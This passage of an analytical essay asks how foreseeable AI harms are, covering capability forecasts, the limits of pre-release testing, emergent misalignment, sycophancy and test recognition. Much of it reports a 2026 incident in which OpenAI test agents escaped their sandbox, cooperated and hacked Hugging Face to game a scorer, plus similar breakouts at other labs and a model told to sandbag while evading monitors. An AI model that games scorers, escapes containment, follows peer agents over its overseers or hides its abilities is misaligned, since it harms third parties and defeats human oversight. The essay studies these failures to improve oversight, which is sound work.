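Every forecast in the table had the direction right, but this was easy because the best score on a fixed test cannot fall. Some forecasts expected progress to be faster than it was, and others expected it to be slower. Progress on the quantities that *AI 2027* predicted was about 65% as fast as in its scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. But most people expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Company leaders can see their own unreleased models, so some of what surprised outsiders may have been foreseeable inside the companies.

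Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains from low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved.

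His record is too short to prove much about forecasting skill. The outcome fell within the range he gave for three of his five formal forecasts, and far outside it for the other two. If the ranges were meant to be right 80% of the time, a good forecaster would miss two or more of five about a quarter of the time, even if the errors were independent. They probably were not, since faster overall progress would make several forecasts wrong at once.

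Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the economy as a whole. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that society adapts slowly.

In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted in April. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the evidence did not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. People had warned for years that AI would become good at hacking, but they were wrong about when it would happen.

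### How much error defenders can afford

Whether an error of seven months matters depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose a group of banks needs a year to replace its vulnerable software and plans to finish six months before the forecast date. If the ability arrives seven months early, the banks are exposed for one month. If it arrives more than three years early, as Todd's forecast for FrontierMath implied for a score near the top, they will not have started. A forecast that is good enough for a defence that takes weeks can therefore be useless for one that takes years. Forecasting an ability also does not establish how often a model will misuse it, or whether an ability such as answering questions about biology would give a novice real help in a laboratory.

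To build a better record, developers would need to publish forecasts before each large training run. Each forecast would list abilities, including some that no model yet has, with a probability and a range of dates for each. If the results fell within those ranges about as often as the developers expected, over several generations of models and at least one major change in training method, skeptics should accept that new abilities can be predicted. But if dangerous abilities kept appearing that nobody had listed, or kept arriving so early that defenders had no time to act, people who consider new abilities foreseeable should change their minds.

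Scoring those forecasts would require tests that new models have not already mastered. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR is finding it harder to provide such tests. The best models score 94% on FrontierMath, so even a very large advance in mathematics could add only six points.

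## Whether testing before release can reveal rare or new behaviour

A company may know what a new model can do but not how often it will do it. To find out, companies run thousands of tests before release. If no test produces a harmful result, the model may be safe, or it may fail only rarely or in unusual situations that the tests missed. Simple algebra shows how common failures could still be.

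### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that n tests in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a run would be very unlikely, so testers can reasonably rule out any p that gives the run less than a 5% chance. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

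Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a product that people use 100 million times a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
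| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But 10,000 tests without a failure are not enough to tell a model that never fails from one that fails 30,000 times a day. How much that matters depends on the harm. If the failures are rude answers, 30,000 a day would be a nuisance, but a single failure could be a disaster if it helped someone start an epidemic.

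The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a company tests 100 situations and words each one in 100 ways, its 10,000 tests may reveal little more than 100 would, and the limit would then be closer to 3% than to 0.03%. Single-question tests are also weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works for hours with a company's files.

A determined misuser breaks both assumptions by choosing requests deliberately and learning from each refusal. If one request in ten million gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will probably miss it, but a person who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. Persistence also helps, because a request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts.

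Measuring how many attempts an attacker needs is therefore more informative for misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, includes such a test. The security firm Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material the model would read while working. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

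### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A model that refuses a request almost every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying, and a thousand harmless answers would not reveal that chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each query. For a particular harmful answer, researchers can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model gives to each successive token, without waiting for the answer to appear.

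Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it will shrink by about a third with each further tenfold increase in queries. That gives a chance of about one in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries, and one in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000. The company would have had a warning even if every answer in its tests was harmless.

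To check the method, Jones and colleagues made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for sets up to a thousand times larger. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and some misses were very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

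They also tested ordinary business use by giving a model 100,000 different sets of instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. The forecasts here were off by an average of five percentage points, although a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does with real tools.

Public products handle billions of queries a day, far more than the largest set in the study. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to continue at that scale, but checking this would have been too expensive. Their test queries also came from the same source as the queries they were forecasting, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. The method makes the rule of three much less restrictive in familiar conditions, but someone must first name the behaviour to look for.

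### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took people's conversations with an existing model, removed anything that identified the users, and deleted the model's last reply. A new model then wrote its own reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same checks on its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

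The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, including the best and worst forecasts. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
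| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The typical forecast was good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Over three releases, the forecasts correctly predicted in 20 of 27 cases whether a rate of prohibited content, such as hate or help with crime, would rise or fall. When the rate changed by at least half, they were right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts.

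However, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. Many rates had hardly changed, so the old rates were already good predictions. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the forecast was closer than the old rate for eight. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be. A company that trusted the forecast for the browser trick would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

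According to OpenAI's summary, the company registered its forecasts in advance. Williams and colleagues report registering a first set before the release and a revised set about six weeks later, after improving the method but before looking at the outcomes. The first set did not beat the old rates either.

Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not accurately reproduce the software around the model. Williams and colleagues estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect reproduction. If so, better engineering could remove much of this error, but it would not help with very rare failures, because OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that threshold would occur almost 500 times a day.

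Replaying conversations can also uncover behaviour that nobody has listed. The browser trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. This example covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and which they already knew about when they ran the search.

Agents are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools. When this second model had access to copies of the original code and records of earlier tool use, another model could tell its imitations from real responses no better than chance.

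OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra, replaying more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and found about half as many serious warning signs as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests in Astra's safety report show that a perfect score on one test may be a poor guide to the next. Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer's decision to block an action, but in 19% of trials where the obstacle was a warning or an access restriction in the software it was using, it looked for a way round. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

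### Behaviour that nobody was looking for

Some common failures escape testing because nobody asks the questions that would reveal them. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an example they first reported in February 2025. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer.

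After retraining, GPT-4o gave such answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the code.

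Owain Evans, who supervised the project, told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that predicted the result. His team had also described the experiment to some people without revealing the result, and they did not expect it. The follow-up paper *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes the people surveyed as experts. Evans called the survey "little", so although it is good evidence that the result surprised researchers, it is only weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen it.

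The size of the effect depends on the model and the questions. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the most striking rates came from hand-picked questions, and that cleaner tests of one open model found rates of only 4% to 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it in few open models. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions and found rates of 27% to 35% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, so hand-picked questions cannot explain the whole effect.

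If 20% of answers were bad, testers would need only 14 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. But nobody had a reason to ask about marriage or world government when testing a model retrained on code. Researchers now do, and they have begun to work out which models are most susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that a model's size and initial alignment help predict its susceptibility. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the extra training could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

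A test designed for a known problem can miss a version of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a misaligned GPT-4o with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Its bad answers to the standard questions almost disappeared, but they came back on two of the eight questions when the instructions resembled those in the original programming tasks.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up.

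The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

People tend to like flattery, so a larger trial of what users liked would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. But this kind of harm was foreseeable. Researchers had already studied sycophancy, and OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged it. The company could have measured sycophancy before release, and it later said it would do so in future.

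OpenAI also concluded that it "can't predict every issue" and that some problems would first show up in real use. This makes fast detection more important. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a model to search users' reactions for signs that something has gone wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI limited the damage from its model within days because it ran that model on its own servers.

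### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly recognise tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of conversations and tasks as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests. These often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It classified only about 5% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

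If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often it misbehaves in tests, but not in ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well in all 10,000 tests but recognises 99% of them. Only the other 100 provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the upper limit for ordinary use rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the results set no upper limit for ordinary use.

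In the worst case, a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, but a model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently internally. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier research in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how they complied with requests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when their reasoning mentioned a test. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because dangerous requests both look like tests and deserve refusal.

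Developers have started to discount some of their own test results. Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests that tempted models to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also detected tests without mentioning them. The tests were also far from independent of one another, because they were many variations on just three situations.

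Counting how often a model mentions a test will not solve the problem. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5 describes a significant amount of test recognition, which the model did not always put into words. Models can also hide their abilities during capability tests. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform without getting caught, the model was able to evade the company's monitors. Because OpenAI told it to do this, the result shows that Astra can hide its abilities but doesn't show that it tends to.

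### Comparing forecasts with what happens

The study by Williams and colleagues comes close to the kind of record that could settle how much tests reveal. Its main weakness is that one company chose the behaviours, made the forecasts, held the conversation data and graded the results. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see such conversations because they are private. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outsiders could use this method to detect large problems but would struggle to check a company's precise figures.

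For a more convincing record, each developer would need to give its forecasts to an independent body before release, with a range for every rate and a fixed method of measurement. Auditors with access to real conversations would then measure the outcomes and look for harmful behaviour missing from the developer's list. The record would need to cover several companies and at least one large change in how people use the models, such as a move from chatting to delegating work to agents. Williams and colleagues compared fairly similar models and warn against assuming that their results would hold after such a change.

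If the forecasts were consistently more accurate than the previous model's rates, and searches before release found most of the new behaviours that later appeared, that would be strong evidence against the view that ordinary misbehaviour is unpredictable. Repeated errors as large as the one for the browser trick, or common new behaviours that a thorough search before release had missed, would support that view. OpenAI has continued the forecasts, and its safety report for GPT-5.5 also uses realistic conversations to estimate rates of prohibited content.

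Failures that happen once in hundreds of millions of uses are too rare for this comparison. Companies could publish forecasts made with Jones and colleagues' method and count the failures after release, which would show whether the curve holds at that scale. If even one case of a harm is unacceptable, the count would come too late, and a company would need safeguards that do not depend on its forecast.

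## Whether the 2026 break-ins by AI agents were foreseeable

Testing a model can cause harm if the model gets out of the test. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it "unprecedented". Both descriptions can be true, because people can foresee a kind of event that has never happened. The dispute is about how much OpenAI knew in advance and whether it should have acted on that knowledge.

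### The break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. Its models had never solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the attack, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

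Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on the other models and data it hosts for customers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) described the immediate consequences as limited but pointed out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

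Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it found that the attackers were its own agents.

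In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a six-day inquiry they carried out at OpenAI's offices for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They identified about 1,200 agents that had been in contact with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

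### What people knew before July

The table lists the main warnings. Except for METR's analysis, the entries for May to July come from OpenAI's own published account and coverage of it by Axios and in CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

| Date | Warning | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| From about 2016 | AI systems earn rewards in ways their designers did not intend. One circled a boat-racing course collecting targets instead of finishing the race | Anyone who followed the research |
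| Months before July 2026 | Two OpenAI employees write that the company is not monitoring tests of its newest models properly | The executives they wrote to |
| 19 May | METR publishes an analysis of 44 cases of misbehaviour by AI agents | Anyone |
| Late May | Agents communicate and use the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about the agents' activity | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
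| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation | Security staff, who did not know the significance of what the other team had seen |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | The staff running them |

By the end of May, outsiders had good reason to expect agents to cheat. On tasks that take a person eight hours or more, at least 16% of the agents' successful attempts involved cheating, according to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). On a hacking task, an agent that is good at hacking can cheat by breaking into something. Fortune (2026) noted, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, that researchers and policy analysts had been warning of such incidents for years.

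The employees' warning was about monitoring and did not predict an attack. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report republished by Business Standard. The reporters had seen the emails. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously but needs to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* ("OpenAI reportedly received warnings from employees before its AI went out of control, but executives ignored them").

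### What nobody seems to have predicted

None of these warnings mentioned hundreds of agents attacking a company together. In its technical report, which CyberScoop quotes, OpenAI called the attack the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The agents divided up the work, and some put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks. Others refused to take part. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

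OpenAI had reason to watch for cooperation. It had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it now thinks the unauthorised cooperation came from such training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of incidents like this to establish whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. OpenAI's records suggest that it did not emerge suddenly, because unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the model.

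OpenAI found these trends only afterwards, using a monitor it had improved with knowledge of the attack. In May it might not have thought to measure them, just as nobody had thought to ask a model retrained on insecure code for marriage advice. So the evidence shows that people did not predict the joint action, but it doesn't show that predicting it was impossible.

The target would have been much harder to predict. A forecaster would have had to guess that the agents would misunderstand how OpenAI was scoring them and then look for the answer on Hugging Face. The agents had already searched an application on another cloud platform, Modal, and found nothing useful. But OpenAI didn't need to predict the target to stop the test when the agents got online.

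### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. The state wants court orders to change those practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

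Bonta also writes that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This unpredictability is part of his argument that the attack was foreseeable. The owner of an unpredictable dog cannot say whom it will bite, or when, but can foresee that it may bite someone if it gets out. Similarly, a company has more reason to secure the place where it tests an agent if the agent's actions are harder to predict.

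According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The July attack therefore seems not to have been a freak event, but the total does not show what OpenAI knew beforehand. Some incidents may have happened after the attack, and OpenAI may have discovered others only when it searched its records after July. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Bonta's argument depends most on the incidents OpenAI already knew about when it resumed testing on 7 July.

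Responding publicly for OpenAI, Pusateri said that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. News outlets had reported no formal answer in court by late November, and no court had ruled on the allegations. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

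Pusateri's point is only a limited defense of OpenAI. If every major laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but it can hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

### The safeguards that OpenAI left off

OpenAI's own account supports part of California's case. The company says it did not use all the safeguards from its public products in these tests because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later designed a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran an automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

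Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the break-in. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, seven of the 700 would have remained. Seven agents might have been too few to sustain a joint attack, or one might have been enough to start it. OpenAI also had a reason to omit instructions that restrain a model, since a restrained model may not show its full ability.

That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a company can watch a test without changing what the model does. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That might have been enough time to stop them.

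However, the "current" system is the one OpenAI was using in August, after it had studied the attack. A fairer check would apply the monitor as it stood in early July, before the attack, to records of many tests, including harmless ones. This would show whether the monitor would have caught the attack and how many false alarms staff would have had to handle.

### Hindsight bias and a fair test

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. People who had been told an ending rated it more likely than people who had been told none.

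The same bias affects judgements about blame. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people to decide, before any flood, whether a city should pay for extra precautions against one. Three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others learned that the city had taken no precautions and a flood had followed, and most of them found the city negligent. A procedure meant to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

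OpenAI writes in its blog post that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the full technical report it writes that they "could have". The report's wording means only that someone had the information, not that the company ought to have acted on it.

One way to allow for hindsight is to ask whether a careful company would have acted on the same signs even if no break-ins had followed. A careful company would have acted on the signs in late May, because OpenAI had forbidden the agents to use the internet and a team saw them using it. A laboratory that found a supposedly sealed room open would likewise investigate, whether or not anything had escaped. At OpenAI the information did not reach the people who needed it, just as the engineer's warning did not before the accident at Three Mile Island.

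The alarm on 27 June is harder to judge. Staff looked into it at the time and decided they did not need to stop the test. That may have been reasonable if similar alarms had nearly always proved harmless. For example, if OpenAI got 100 such alarms a year and only one would lead to a break-in, stopping for a day after every alarm would mean losing 100 days of testing. But if staff could clear 95 of the alarms within half an hour each, they would need to stop only five times, and the checks would take about 50 hours in total. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alarms it received or how they turned out.

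There is less doubt that the break-ins were foreseeable by early July. This judgement does not depend on hindsight, because OpenAI treated the agents' activity as a security incident several days before they attacked Hugging Face. It blocked the routes it had found and revoked credentials, but resumed testing before it understood that the agents had been cooperating and getting online.

The employees' emails also predate the attack, but people are quoting them now because of what followed, and people rarely quote warnings of disasters that never happened. Still, the employees were asking for better monitoring of tests, and OpenAI already monitored much of its other work, so the request would have been sensible even without an attack.

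Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the outside investigators covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had set. They could establish how the agents behaved during the attack, but not how staff had handled the warnings in May and June. Records of that may emerge in the lawsuit.

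OpenAI has since adopted a rule for the most severe alarms. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This will make OpenAI's future decisions easier to judge, because after another incident investigators could check whether staff followed the rule instead of having to imagine what they should have thought.

### Break-ins at other companies

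Three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Booth wrote that the incident was unlikely to be the last if the industry failed to learn from it. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, also said he expected more. Within weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests, and Google later disclosed the same.

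Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to conceal what they did. Google's Gemini broke into three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported a break-in by a Meta model.

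A similar incident occurred in July, when the British government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. But when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a developer that relied on its answers to ethical questions would have been misled about its behaviour.

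These cases make it unlikely that the attack on Hugging Face was due only to something peculiar to OpenAI. 杨 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who used to work at OpenAI, blames the company's poor security and careless training but thinks other AI companies are not much better. The immediate causes differed. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, whereas Anthropic's models were online because staff set up a test incorrectly, a kind of mistake that people can foresee without a theory of AI.

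OpenAI made its responsibility for the attack public on 21 July. Later disclosures of other break-ins don't show that OpenAI should have expected the attack, because it did not have that information at the time. If some of those break-ins turn out to have happened earlier, they will show that companies could have discovered the problem by checking their own records. Since 21 July, every developer has known that an agent may attack outside systems during a test, so a developer that runs such a test without monitoring can no longer claim to be surprised by that kind of harm.

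### What each position can take from the case

| What someone might have tried to predict or control | Position before the attack |
|---|---|
| Kind: agents leave a test and attack outside systems | Foreseeable, at the latest once OpenAI's staff saw agents online in May |
| Instance: hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face | No known forecast |
| Timing | Nobody could name the day, but the danger was already present in late May |
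| Frequency | Unknown. The number of incidents is of little use without the number of tests |
| Prevention | Possible by stopping the tests. The barrier alone was not enough |
| Containment | Possible in principle, but OpenAI was not monitoring these tests closely enough |
| Recovery | Partial. Companies can replace stolen passwords but cannot make copied data secret again |

People who think some AI harms are unpredictable can cite the agents' joint action and the failure of the barrier. OpenAI had tested the barrier, but the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. Perrow described this sort of accident, and it weakens the argument that operators can make an agent safe just by limiting its access. But engineers can assume a barrier has unknown flaws without being able to list them, which is why they add monitoring and a way to stop the test. The attack therefore does not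 show that these agents were impossible to control.

OpenAI could have avoided the attack without a scientific breakthrough, by acting on its own alarms and extending its existing monitoring to these tests. This supports the view that AI harms are manageable, but it doesn't show that companies will reliably take such measures. OpenAI had better information than anyone else, warnings from its own staff and a strong interest in avoiding a scandal, yet it kept testing, partly to meet a release schedule. The measures that would have worked in July may also become less effective, since Pachocki reports that models are getting better at manipulating the reasoning that OpenAI monitors.

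The attack was also easier for OpenAI to foresee than for Hugging Face. OpenAI could see the warning signs, but Hugging Face did not know the test was taking place and could prepare only for break-ins in general. Hugging Face still discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. This supports the case for defences that do not depend on predicting the attacker, although Hugging Face's defences did not stop the agents from copying private data.

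## Market manipulation and market instability

Traders let software buy and sell without human approval long before language models existed, so people in finance have decades of experience with accidents caused by automated trading. People who call AI harms unpredictable often cite market manipulation, but the phrase can cover several harms. A person may use AI to mislead investors. A pricing or trading system may learn harmful behavior nobody asked for. Or many systems, each working as intended, may react to one another and cause a crash.

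### Using AI to mislead investors

In 1814, fraudsters in London spread a rumour that Napoleon was dead and sold government bonds as the price rose. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. American share prices fell about 1% and recovered within minutes, once the agency denied the story. In May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a smaller dip that ended just as quickly.

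AI made the Pentagon picture easier to produce, but this kind of harm is two centuries old, and a prompt denial still ended the harm in this case. AI could make such frauds more frequent, because one person can now produce many convincing fakes. Some may be about small companies, which would be slower than the White House to issue a denial. The law already covers these frauds, since the person behind them means to deceive.

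### Pricing software that learned not to compete

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether pricing software could learn to keep prices high without being told to. In the main simulation, two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to make, and a separate algorithm set each seller's price. Ordinary competition would lead both to charge about 1.47, while a cartel would charge about 1.92. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices covering roughly that range and could see what both sellers had charged in the previous round.

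The algorithms used a method called Q-learning. Each one kept a table of estimates, called Q, of the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. The situation was the previous round's pair of prices, so the table had 225 situations and 3,375 entries. An algorithm usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random. After each round it updated one entry:

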